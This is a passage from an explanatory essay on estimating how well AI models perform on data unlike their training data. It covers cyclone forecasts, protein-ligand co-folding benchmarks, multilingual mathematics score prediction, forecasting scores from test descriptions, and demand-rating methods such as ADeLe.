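The same is true of the strongest hurricane forecasts so far. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, by Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), describes Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones. The model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. It also predicted wind speed better than a specialised American model, which earlier global AI models had failed to do. On rapid intensification, such as Lee's, it scored 0.5, compared with just under 0.3 for the leading operational models. The score is the number of correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, misses and false alarms.

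DeepMind added strong storms to the training data rather than withholding them. The model learned from about 20 terabytes of global weather data and a 10-megabyte database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The database supplied the cyclones' peak winds, which the global data are too coarse to show. Models trained only on coarse data still struggle with peak winds. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN, another Google DeepMind model, beat ECMWF's ensemble at locating about 90% of the 2025 storms they compared, but still tended to underestimate peak winds. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), the Chinese model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall but did worse on the few storms that turned suddenly.

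### Molecules sorted by similarity

Withholding test cases by date avoids retraining the model. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to models that help chemists design drugs. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models predict the shape of the protein together with the position of the small molecule, or ligand, in the pocket. The benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 protein–ligand complexes that became public after the models' training data ended on 30 September 2021. The paper tested four models, which a review on the site PREreview lists as AlphaFold 3, Protenix, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

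Laboratories often publish many variants of one structure, so a recent complex may closely resemble one in the training data. The benchmark therefore gives each complex a similarity score from 0 to 100, based on its closest match in the training data. The score depends on both how much of the binding pocket the two complexes share and how well their ligands overlap in shape and chemical features. A prediction usually counts as correct if the ligand's atoms lie within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, on a root-mean-square average. This distance is slightly longer than a bond between two carbon atoms.

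The models' success rate fell almost linearly as similarity to the training data decreased, to about 20% for the least familiar complexes, according to IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models*. Škrinjar and colleagues concluded that the models "largely memorize" ligand positions. Later models have improved little on the least familiar complexes. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) tested four models on 90 ligands with similarity scores below 20, and made 25 predictions for each.

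| Model | Success of the most confident prediction | Average success of all 25 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 28.9% | 25.6% |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Protenix | 21.1% | 21.8% |
| OpenDDE | 15.6% | 18.0% |

With 90 ligands, the 95% confidence interval for AlphaFold 3 is about nine points either way, so the order of the top models is uncertain. The models' own confidence was of little use for choosing among predictions, and for Protenix and OpenDDE a random choice would have done slightly better. Agreement among predictions may be a better guide. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) compares the 25 predictions with one another and finds that accuracy is higher where they agree. But the forecasts for Hurricane Lee show that agreement can be a poor guide when a whole class of cases is missing from training.

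The overall scores look far better. *Pearl* (2025) reports that its model found a correct and physically plausible position for 85.2% of the benchmark, compared with 74.4% for AlphaFold 3. These figures count the best of several predictions, so they are not directly comparable with the table. They also come mostly from familiar cases. In the version of the benchmark on Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page, 76 of 2,073 complexes score below 20 for similarity to the training data and 477 score above 80, so a model could fail on all 76 and lose less than four percentage points. In *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, Walters observes that two newer models, Pearl and a preview of OpenFold3, still struggle with complexes unlike their training data.

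An older comparison, *PoseBusters* (2023), suggests that unfamiliar complexes are not simply harder for every method. The deep-learning models did worse on proteins unlike those in a standard training set, while conventional docking programs, which search for a good fit using a physical or empirical score, did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar proteins.

Information supplied with the question can affect a model's performance, as can similarity to the training data. *MIRAGE* (2026) gave the model Boltz-2 an alignment of related protein sequences for each of 50 complexes from unfamiliar protein families. With the alignments, Boltz-2 solved 22 complexes that it had failed without them, and it still solved all those it had solved before. On familiar families, the alignments made no difference to its success rate.

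Unfamiliar ligands do not always cause failure. In *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, three co-folding models placed 92% to 94% of ligands in the right part of the pocket, compared with 83% for a conventional docking program. Many of the ligands were unlike those in training, but all 557 complexes involved the same enzyme. The result is therefore more encouraging for a drug company working on a well-studied protein than for one working on a protein whose pocket nobody has described.

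### What counts as outside the training data

Materials scientists have run many tests that withhold a whole category of materials from training. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, removed all materials containing a given element, or any element from a given row or column of the periodic table, and tested models on those materials. Such tests may require only interpolation, which means estimating a value between known cases. If a developer removes every potassium compound, for example, the training data can still include compounds of sodium and rubidium, which sit directly above and below potassium in the periodic table and behave much like it. *Known Unknowns* (2025) argues that extrapolation to new kinds of material "often reduces to interpolation", while predicting a property value higher or lower than any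 in training is much harder.

The dispute can become circular. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in quantum chemistry, describes interpolation as "judged only after application", so a system counts as within a model's domain if the model is accurate on it. By that definition, no model can succeed at extrapolation, and the label "interpolation" can't help predict anything before release.

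A developer therefore needs to fix a measure of distance before seeing the results, and choose one relevant to the answer. The cyclones show why a single variable is not enough. The models failed on Category 5 storms even though mid-latitude storms had put their pressures within the training range. Two models also forecast the Dubai storm well, although its rainfall was far outside the local training range. Sun and colleagues call Dubai a "regional" gray swan and reserve "global" for events stronger than any physically similar event anywhere in the training data. Combinations of variables can also matter when each variable is ordinary by itself. In an experiment with a program that generates rainstorms, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) withheld the 96 storms with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane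 Harvey.

Developers then need to check whether the distance measure predicts error. If accuracy falls steadily as distance grows, as it does in Runs N' Poses, they can use a new case's distance to estimate the risk of error. If accuracy does not change, either the model generalises well or the measure does not capture the differences that affect accuracy. Reporting results by distance band keeps the many close cases from masking results on the few distant ones, and comparing the model with a method that does not learn from the same data helps separate unfamiliar cases from difficult ones.

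### What withholding data costs

Training one version of FourCastNet took about a week on four A100 processors, so the 25 versions needed roughly 700 processor-days. Sun and colleagues chose the model partly because newer ones take much more computing power to train. A developer of a large language model would have to run the experiment on a smaller version and hope that the larger one generalises in the same way, or alter a finished model by further training, which would leave the same ambiguity as the Dubai result.

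Withholding by date takes fewer resources, but less of the benchmark remains usable as new models train on more recent structures. *BioEmu2* (2026) used the Runs N' Poses benchmark but removed 584 complexes that laboratories had deposited before the cutoff, although the public database released them later. It also left Boltz-2 out of the comparison because that model's training data ran past the cutoff.

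Removing a random quarter of the weather data did not visibly harm FourCastNet, but a field with only a few hundred examples may need all of them for training. A developer can withhold some examples from a test version and then release a version trained on everything. The released model will probably be better in the withheld region, but the developer will have no unseen examples left there to measure the improvement.

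The clinics' developer could run the experiment in a language that already has medical tests. It would train a small model on ordinary but no medical text in that language, then measure how much medical ability carries over from English. If little carries over, the developer would have a strong reason not to rely on the English scores. A good result would be less conclusive, because the clinics' language has far less ordinary text and may have no close relative among the larger languages.

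## Predicting mathematics scores in a language with no test

The clinics' developer could predict a score from things it can look up, such as the model's size and the number of web pages in the language, instead of training a special model to see what carries over from English. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions on school mathematics in 15 languages. For a language left out of the analysis, a model's predicted score differed from its measured score by six percentage points on average. Adding results from ten problems in that language reduced the error to about four points. But some predictions were badly wrong, one by 52 points.

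### The same problems in every language

Suppose a model scores 90% on a Danish mathematics exam and 60% on a Marathi one. It may be worse at Marathi, or the Marathi exam may be harder. Matched items, which pose the same problems in every language, distinguish between these explanations. Mathematics suits this design because a correct answer stays correct in translation. In medicine, a translated question may need a different answer because the recommended drug can differ between regions.

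*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced the first matched test of this kind, MGSM, which has 250 problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics in English, and their translations into ten other languages. To reduce the risk that models had already seen the problems in training, Enevoldsen and colleagues built a test from templates, which are problems with blanks for names and numbers. A program fills the blanks and calculates the new answer. Their test has 100 templates in each of 15 languages and 20 versions of each template, for a total of 30,000 problems.

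Native speakers corrected translations drafted by language models and substituted local currencies, units and names. They also reviewed the templates that Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly, in case the wording was at fault. This work affected the results; in Icelandic, average scores on the uncorrected machine translations differed by more than one point from those on the corrected ones.

Google researchers had already found that a faulty test can badly distort a comparison between languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined MGSM after GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but only 80% in French. Some translations had changed the problem, for example by turning a discount on every second glass into a discount on each additional glass. The scoring program also misread French numbers such as "2.000", which means two thousand. After the researchers fixed both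 kinds of error, GPT-5's French gap shrank to 1.2 points. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, rose from 45.2% to 91.2% in Bengali, mainly because the new program could read Bengali numerals.

### The statistical model

Enevoldsen and colleagues ran open models from nine families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Some could reason in writing before answering, and the team tested most of these with that mode both on and off. They excluded two set-ups that mostly failed to produce usable answers, which left 46 set-ups.

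They then fitted a logistic model, which predicts the probability *p* that a given set-up solves a given problem. It works with the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which equal 0 when *p* is 50%, 1 when it is 73% and 2 when it is 88%. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ size + *β*₂ pages + *β*₃ reasoning + *β*₄ distance + *β*₅ tokens + interactions + *u*(family) + *u*(model) + *u*(set-up) + *u*(template) + *u*(language) + *u*(model in language)

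The *β* terms are fixed effects, which apply to all models and languages. The *u* terms are random effects, each of which adjusts for what the predictors leave unexplained about one particular family, template, language and so on. The fit treats these adjustments as draws from normal distributions centred on zero. Because every template appears in every language, the fit can estimate the difficulty of a template separately from the difficulty of a language.

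Such adjustments can change a conclusion. GSM-Symbolic, the English benchmark that supplied the templates, reported that models consistently did worse on new versions of familiar problems. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the 25 GSM-Symbolic models with an adjustment for each question and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder.

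The table gives the main coefficients from Enevoldsen and colleagues. Each one, except the coefficient for reasoning, is for a one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor. The last column applies each coefficient to a problem that a model would otherwise solve half the time.

| Predictor | Change | Coefficient | New chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 3.6 times as many parameters | 1.77 | 85% |
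| Web pages in the language | 7.3 times as many pages | 0.77 | 68% |
| Reasoning mode | On instead of off | 0.67 | 66% |
| Grammatical distance from English | One standard deviation further | −0.25 | 44% |
| Tokenizer inefficiency | One standard deviation worse than other models in that language | −0.04 | 49% |

The page counts come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. Grammatical distance summarises 103 features, such as word order and case endings. The tokenizer is the part of a language model that divides text into chunks, and an inefficient one cuts words into many small pieces. The tokenizer coefficient is too small to distinguish from zero, but languages grammatically far from English also tend to split into more pieces in every model (the correlation is 0.8), so the coefficient for distance probably includes part of the effect of inefficient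 tokenization.

The paper gives the effect of model size as 1.77 in the abstract and the full table of estimates, but as 1.88 in the discussion of the results. The second value matches a separate analysis that left out reasoning, so 1.77 is the right value for the model described here.

The interaction terms let the effect of one predictor depend on another. Web pages matter less for large models and for models that reason. For a model one standard deviation larger than average, the coefficient for pages falls from 0.77 to about 0.51. Part of this drop is an artefact, because strong models already score close to 100% in well-documented languages and have little room to improve. When Enevoldsen and colleagues kept only models that scored below 90% in English, the interaction shrank by about 30%. The penalty for grammatical distance was no smaller for larger models.

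Models lose some of these points for reasons other than misunderstanding the question. The team checked whether each response contained the right starting numbers, intermediate results and final answer. The effect of web pages grew at each stage, from 0.32 to 0.45 to 0.77. Some of the last increase may come from formatting. The instructions asked for the final answer in a box, in standard mathematical markup, and a response with no readable answer counted as wrong. Models used the box in 94.5% of German responses but only 77.1% of Marathi ones.

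### What Marathi costs in model size

The abstract illustrates these effects by estimating that a model with 32 billion parameters performs in Marathi like one with 10 billion in English, so Marathi needs a model roughly three times as large. To compare size with web pages, Enevoldsen and colleagues converted both coefficients into effects per doubling. Doubling the parameters adds 0.99 to the log-odds, and doubling the web pages adds 0.25. Doubling the parameters therefore has about the same effect as doubling the pages four times, or having about 15 times as many. These figures also appear to come from the analysis without reasoning. The coefficients in the table above give 0.95 and 0.27, so doubling the parameters would have the same effect as having about 11 times as many pages.

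Scores within individual model families suggest a bigger penalty than a factor of three. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.0% in Marathi, while in English the 7-billion-parameter version scored 92.1% and even the 3-billion version scored 81.5%. Gemma 3 27B scored 86.7% in Marathi, about the same as the 4-billion version in English (87.1%), so matching the English score took nearly seven times as many parameters. One likely reason is that extra parameters help less in English than in most languages, so a much smaller model can still score as well in English as a large one does in Marathi. An average trade-off between model size and pages does not capture this, so a developer who took the factor of three literally would expect too much of a large model in Marathi.

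### Leaving one language out

To imitate a language with no test, the team left out one of the 15 languages, fitted the statistical model to the other 14, and predicted every score in the one left out. They repeated this for each language. Each prediction used the predictors and estimates from the other languages for the family, the AI model and the templates. The team set the adjustments for the language, and for the AI model in that language, to zero because nobody could know them without a test.

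The mean absolute error was 3.2 points for a language's average score across all models, and 6.0 points for a single model's score. Predicting that a model would match its average in the other languages would have given an error of almost 10 points. Predicted and measured scores had a correlation of 0.96, but knowing which model was tested explains much of the variation, since the models' averages ranged from 5% to 95%. Language features alone are less predictive. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026) used grammatical features to predict how well training in one language helps in another, and its predictions for left-out languages had a rank correlation of only about 0.6 with the measured results.

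The researchers then added results from a few randomly chosen templates in the missing language.

| Local templates | Error for one model (points) | Error for the language average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Using only one or two templates made the predictions worse. The formula assumes that a template is equally hard in every language, but in a further analysis Enevoldsen and colleagues found that this varies a lot. If the only local problem happens to be awkward in Estonian, the model's estimate of how hard Estonian is will probably be too high. With ten templates, these differences partly cancel out.

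A score based on ten templates alone has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error, of 7.3 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average error is about 5.8 points, close to the average error of the prediction made without local data. Combining the two reduced it to 4.2 points.

A small local test should use different problems instead of many versions of the same few. Even with all 100 templates, a model's score in one language has a standard error of 2.3 points. Unlimited new versions of those templates would reduce that error by at most 3.4%, whereas using 400 templates would halve it.

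Local problems are probably even more valuable when the model is stronger than any in the earlier data, as it is when a developer is about to release its best model. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) studied methods that predict a full benchmark score from a tenth of the questions. When trained on weaker models' results and tested on the strongest 30% of models, nearly all of these methods were less accurate than the plain average on a random sample of questions.

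### Apertus-70B in English

The predictors explain how hard a language is for models in general much better than they explain a particular model's failures in it. Adding the language features removed 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the model-by-language variation, which is what remains after accounting for each model's overall strength and each language's overall difficulty. For example, a model adds to this remaining variation if it does worse in Estonian than its usual level and other models' Estonian results would suggest.

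The worst prediction was for Apertus-70B in English, the language with the most data. The Swiss AI Initiative trained this open model on text from 1,811 languages. Its predicted score, based on its size and the features of English, was 75%. It scored 23%, although it averaged 58.5% in the other 14 languages.

The model can probably do English school mathematics. *Apertus* (2025) reports that it scored 74.6% on GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the English problems, without worked examples in the prompt. This is almost exactly the predicted score. The smaller Apertus-8B shows the same discrepancy, with 25% on the new test and 61.6% in the 2025 report. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports 84.8% on GSM8K for the 70-billion-parameter successor. The low scores may therefore come from how the two models responded to this particular prompt.

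A missing box around the answer is an obvious possible explanation, but the evidence is mixed. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which used a different set-up, a program failed to find Apertus-70B's answer in 0.4% of responses to GSM8K, but in 26.7% of responses to a set of much harder competition problems. Enevoldsen and colleagues have published every response, so anyone could check what went wrong.

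The 52-point miss adds less than a tenth of a point to the overall average error of six points, because the study covers 690 combinations of set-up and language. A school that chose Apertus-70B for English because of the forecast would find it wrong three times out of four if it used the same prompt. A developer who took the 23% as the model's limit would underestimate it. Testing the model on ten local problems would have exposed the discrepancy, since the forecast implies seven or eight right answers and the measured rate implies two or three. Reading the wrong answers would then show whether the arithmetic or the format caused them.

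Other large gaps are harder to attribute to a prompt. Olmo 3.1 32B, an open American model, scored 96.4% in English and averaged 73.2% in the other languages, but scored only 19.3% in Estonian. EuroLLM-22B, which its developers built for European languages, scored 2.1% in Marathi. A count of web pages is the same for every model, so it doesn't reflect what each developer chose to train on. About 90% of the training text of the Olmo 2 models is English, and they scored an average of 42 points lower in other languages. Enevoldsen and colleagues expect that counts from each model's training data would improve the predictions.

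### Smaller languages and other subjects

School mathematics is easy for current models, and high scores leave less room for large prediction errors. The best model in the study scored 98.0% in English and averaged 94.7% in the other languages. After correcting MGSM, Peter and colleagues found that the scores of the strongest closed models differed by at most two points across 11 languages, but they warned that harder tests might still reveal gaps. An average prediction error of six points matters more for a reliable model than for a weak one. If a developer predicts 95% and the true score is 89%, users will see more than twice as many mistakes as expected.

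The study left out closed models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. Mixture-of-experts models are increasingly common, and it is unclear whether their size should be entered as the total number of parameters or the number used for each word.

Few of the 15 languages are truly small. Icelandic has fewer than 400,000 native speakers, about as many as the clinics' language, but its speakers are rich and well connected. Faroese has far fewer speakers, but it was left out of the analysis because it was still awaiting full checks. When the team left out a language, the remaining 14 nearly always included some with more web pages and some with fewer. The clinics' language would probably have fewer pages than any of the 15, so the developer would have to extrapolate. Its page count would also be less reliable, because programs that sort web pages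 by language make more mistakes with small languages.

Evidence from other languages and tasks partly supports the method. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) asked models about the structure of languages and again found that measures of available data best predicted accuracy, followed by similarity to English. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) tested school mathematics in several African languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Amharic, and found that new versions of the problems lowered scores more in languages with less data. In Enevoldsen and colleagues' 15 languages, new versions lowered scores by 3.1 points on average, but the drop was unrelated to the number of web pages in each language. The rules that fit those 15 languages may therefore need changing for languages with less data.

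Applying the method to scientific fields would be harder, because a problem in protein chemistry can't be translated into archaeology. A developer could still leave out one field at a time and predict its score from features such as the number of public papers. But without equivalent problems in each field, a low score could mean either that models are weak in the field or that its test is hard. Matching problems across fields might work for narrower skills. For example, researchers could ask models to run the same statistical analysis on data from soil science, ecology and cancer research, and have a program check the answers.

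The number of fields would matter too. The study had only 15 languages from which to estimate the effects of web pages and grammar, and more problems per language would not have changed that. A comparable study of science would need good tests in at least 15 fields, and data-sparse fields have few such tests. Forecasting from a written description of a test would not require measuring features of each field, but the forecasts would still need to be checked against results.

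Testing a model on a handful of local problems requires fewer assumptions. Specialists would probably write ten separate questions rather than templates with 20 versions each. In the mathematics study, a score on ten original problems had a standard error of 10.6 points. That is too imprecise to choose between two similar models, but more than precise enough to reveal a prediction error as large as the one for Apertus-70B.

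## Forecasting a score before the test exists

Writing even ten local questions takes doctors time, so a developer may want a rough idea of the score first. At that stage it has only a plan for what the questions would ask, where they would come from and how the answers would be scored. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can forecast a score from this kind of description. On results from newly released papers, GPT-5's forecasts were off by 14 points on average and had a correlation of 0.78 with the measured scores. That is much better than guessing, but too imprecise for most release decisions.

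### Descriptions with the results removed

The researchers' collection, PRECOG, pairs 2,290 descriptions of tests with scores from the research literature. Each score is one number from a table in a paper, such as GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of word puzzles. A program located the paper that reported the score and the paper that introduced the test, and GPT-5-mini wrote a description from the two. The description covers the task, the source of the data, the scoring rule, anything that makes the questions hard, and the prompting method. It leaves out the name of the test and all results. Reviewers compared 30 descriptions with the papers and found no test names or scores in the descriptions. All the scores are for GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the forecaster mainly has to judge how hard a test is.

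A test of forecasting is valid only if the forecaster has not already seen the result. About two thirds of the scores come from papers published in 2025, after the forecasters' training data ended. GPT-5's average error was 14.6 points on these scores and 14.7 on those from older papers, so it does not seem to have relied on memory. Web search was a greater risk, because an audit found that GPT-5's built-in search made about 70% of the source papers identifiable. The researchers replaced it with a search tool that blocked those papers.

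The strictest check used papers that search engines had not yet indexed. Between 5 and 23 September 2025, a program run daily collected 52 new papers with 79 usable scores, and GPT-5 forecast the scores immediately. This time GPT-5 could use its built-in search, but the researchers discarded any forecast for which it had found the paper.

The descriptions may still hint at the scores. GPT-5-mini was given the real score when it wrote each description, so that it could find the right entry in the table. It left the number out, but knowing that a model solved 6% of some puzzles may lead a writer to describe them as harder. The clinics' developer would have to describe its test without knowing the score.

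| Scores to forecast | Forecaster | Average error (points) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 from new papers | The same number every time | 25.5 | – |
| 79 from new papers | GPT-5 without search | 15.0 | 0.74 |
| 79 from new papers | GPT-5 with search | 14.0 | 0.78 |
| 140 from the main collection | The same number every time | 21.7 | – |
| 140 from the main collection | Seven researchers | 19.6 | 0.40 |
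| 140 from the main collection | GPT-5 | 13.6 | 0.69 |

The "same number" in the table is the true average of the scores, which nobody could know in advance, so real guesswork would do slightly worse. The seven researchers were six graduate students and a professor, all specialists in language processing and machine learning. Each made 20 forecasts, with two or three minutes for each and no chance to look anything up. GPT-5 clearly beat these quick judgements, but this doesn't show whether it would beat a careful forecast by someone who knows the test's subject.

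### What a 14-point error means for a release

Suppose the clinics' developer will release its model only if the model can answer at least 80% of medical questions correctly, and GPT-5 forecasts 85%. An average error of 14 points would put the true score at 71% or 99%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 17.5 points, and the chance that the true score is below 80% is about 39%. To be 95% sure of reaching the threshold, the developer would need a forecast of 109%.

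A low forecast is more useful here. If it is below 51%, the developer can be about 95% sure that the model falls short. For a hazardous skill, the developer needs assurance that the score is low. If the limit is 20%, the forecast would have to be below −9% to provide it. These figures are rough because real scores can't fall below 0% or exceed 100%, which limits the errors near either end.

GPT-5 also gave a confidence level with each forecast. For the 23 new scores it forecast with more than 50% confidence, the average error was 9.3 points. Even with errors of that size, the developer would need a forecast of 99% to be 95% sure of passing an 80% threshold. High-confidence forecasts might also be rare for tests in unusual fields.

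A very small test would be about as informative as the forecast. If a model's true success rate is 80%, its score on five randomly chosen questions will be off by about 13 points on average, and its score on ten by about 10 points. Doctors who can write and grade ten representative questions would therefore give the developer a better estimate than GPT-5 did in these experiments. The developer could also combine the test with the forecast, as Enevoldsen and colleagues did when they added local problems to their predictions for school mathematics.

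Since a forecast costs almost nothing, a developer could compare dozens of plans and decide which test to build first. In an example from Park and colleagues that used puzzles from a radio show, the forecast, based only on descriptions, was that GPT-4o would solve 68% of the puzzles callers answer live on air and 14% of the week-long challenges. It solved 65% and 6%. Park and colleagues also varied the number of options in a multiple-choice test. The forecast fell from 86% with five options to 70% with ten and 60% with 25. Only the ten-option version exists. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on it, but that result dates from 2024 and may have been in GPT-5's training data.

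The developer's own model would probably be harder to forecast than GPT-4o, which many papers had already tested. GPT-5's forecasts were off by an average of 13.9 points for GPT-4 and 15.2 for the newer GPT-4o. For a model with no published results, the forecaster would have to guess how strong the model is as well as how hard the test is. Park and colleagues list such models among the cases that future work should examine.

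### Rating what each question demands

Once some questions exist, a developer can forecast a model's success on each one, even if nobody has written the answers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). It rates the demands of each question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more.

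Eleven scales cover mental skills such as logical reasoning, and five cover knowledge of natural science, applied science, social science, formal science and everyday life. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need for it. The method also records the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options. In one psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for reasoning about other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

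Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The instructions described every level of each scale and gave three examples of each level. Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and the correlation between their agreed ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 across the scales.

Next, the researchers estimated a model's ability on each scale. For knowledge of natural science, they kept only the 3,785 questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for that knowledge. They calculated the model's success rate at each level of demand and fitted a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 to near 0 as the demand rises. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, this was 4.3.

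Adding more hard questions to the test would lower the average score, but this number should not change much because the success rate at each difficulty level would stay the same. The estimate also uses only one model's results, so it does not change when researchers test other models.

A developer can compare a model's profile of 18 abilities with the demands of a new question. With four scales instead of 18, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 would probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. For their forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees, for each of 15 models. The training data were the questions' ratings and the model's record of successes and failures. Each forest gives the probability that its model will succeed on a new question, and the average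 of these probabilities is a forecast for the whole test.

They scored the forecasts with the measure Cacioli applied to models' confidence, which here is the probability that a solved question had received a higher forecast than a failed one (0.5 is chance). They compared the ratings with two methods that work directly from the question's text. One was a language model trained further on the task, and the other averaged numerical representations of the words.

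| Questions to forecast | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Predictions from the demand ratings are no more accurate than the trained language model's on familiar tasks, but they are more accurate on new benchmarks. A method that relies on the wording of questions may learn that a model usually fails questions on some topic, which doesn't help when a new benchmark covers other topics.

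The decline was steeper for the strongest model. For OpenAI's o1, the measure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations. The 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands uncovered, and they contain too few questions hard enough for the best models, which often succeeded even at level 5. The researchers expect a broader collection to make forecasts for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar tasks, but have not shown this. Until then, a developer about to release its best model should expect weaker forecasts than the averages in the table suggest.

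The predicted probabilities were more accurate than their ability to separate solved questions from failed ones would suggest. On new benchmarks, predicted and actual success rates differed by about four percentage points on average. That figure combines results across benchmarks, so it does not show how far off the forecast for any one benchmark would be.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web page about the method, makes the stronger claim that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The page also says the paper has appeared in *Nature*. The closest figure in the 2025 version of the paper is 0.88 for GPT-4o, but it applies to familiar tasks and is not the share of correct predictions. GPT-4o solved 71% of the questions, so someone who always predicted success would be right 71% of the time but score only 0.5 on this measure.

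The clinics' developer could collect real questions from nurses and have a language model rate them, without asking doctors for the answers. However, a single scale covers knowledge of medicine, law, education, business, agriculture and engineering, so a model that knows a lot of contract law and little tropical medicine would get one middling value for both. The scales also don't measure how much text exists in the question's language. An English question and its translation could get almost the same ratings, except perhaps for how unusual they are, even if the model being tested can answer only the English version. The rating model would also need to understand the clinics' language well enough to identify what makes a question hard.

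ADeLe has to run each new model on a large set of questions before forecasting its scores. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) describes a method that needs fewer questions because it also uses the results of earlier models. The new model answers about 100 reference questions, and a predictor trained on the earlier models combines those results with features of a new question to forecast how the new model will do on it. On familiar kinds of questions, this worked about as well as training a separate predictor on the new model's full results. On unfamiliar kinds, the predictions were worse and no version of the method was clearly best. A hundred questions can therefore show how a new model compares with earlier ones, but they cannot make up for a lack of data about a new field. The method also assumes that the new model resembles the earlier ones,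 an assumption ADeLe avoids by using only the new model's own results.

### One labelled picture per category

Some image models, such as OpenCLIP, score how well a picture matches a caption. They can identify dishes without special training by comparing a picture with captions such as "a photo of ekwang" and "a photo of jollof rice" and choosing the best match. *Underrepresented in Foundation Model Pretraining Data?* (Vorster, Maniparambil and colleagues, 2026) uses one labelled picture of each dish to predict how accurately OpenCLIP will do this.

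GPT-5-Nano writes one true caption for a picture of ekwang, grated cocoyam wrapped in leaves, and five false ones that describe other dishes in the collection. If the image model gives the true caption a much higher score than the false ones, it can probably tell the dishes apart. Vorster and colleagues forecast accuracy with a linear formula that uses these scores and the scores for the simple labels. They fitted the formula to 11 datasets and tested it on five others. Writing the captions for six African dishes took 83 seconds and cost less than one US cent.

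| Dataset | Categories | Measured accuracy | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Food | 6 | 38.2% | 41.2% |
| Beans (leaf diseases) | 3 | 39.8% | 26.1% |
| Food-101 | 101 | 83.8% | 74.4% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 101 | 89.3% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 10 | 91.7% | 76.4% |

The average error was 9 points, and the correlation between forecast and measured accuracy was 0.96. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because the model did badly on two of the datasets and well on the other three. A method that could only sort them into "hard" and "easy" would have a correlation of 0.99. The forecasts wrongly ranked African Food above Beans and Caltech-101 above CIFAR-10. The forecast for Beans was also lower than the 33% expected from random guessing among three categories.

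Still, the forecasts would have led to sensible decisions. They correctly warned that the model was unreliable on African dishes and diseased bean leaves, and a farm adviser who needed 80% accuracy would have rejected it whether its true accuracy was 26% or 40%. The method is less suitable for close decisions. Someone who needed 80% on CIFAR-10 would have rejected a model that scores 92%, because the forecast was too low.

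Good false captions also require a text model with knowledge of the subject. GPT-5-Nano could describe other West and Central African dishes, but for tissue samples from a rare disease, it might write false captions that are too easy to reject or happen to be true, so a specialist would have to check them.

### Ranking domains without answers

The clinics probably have thousands of notes, but nobody has marked what a model gets right or wrong about them. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examines whether existing methods can use unlabelled text like this to rank domains from the one where a model does best to the one where it does worst. It does not try to predict exact scores.

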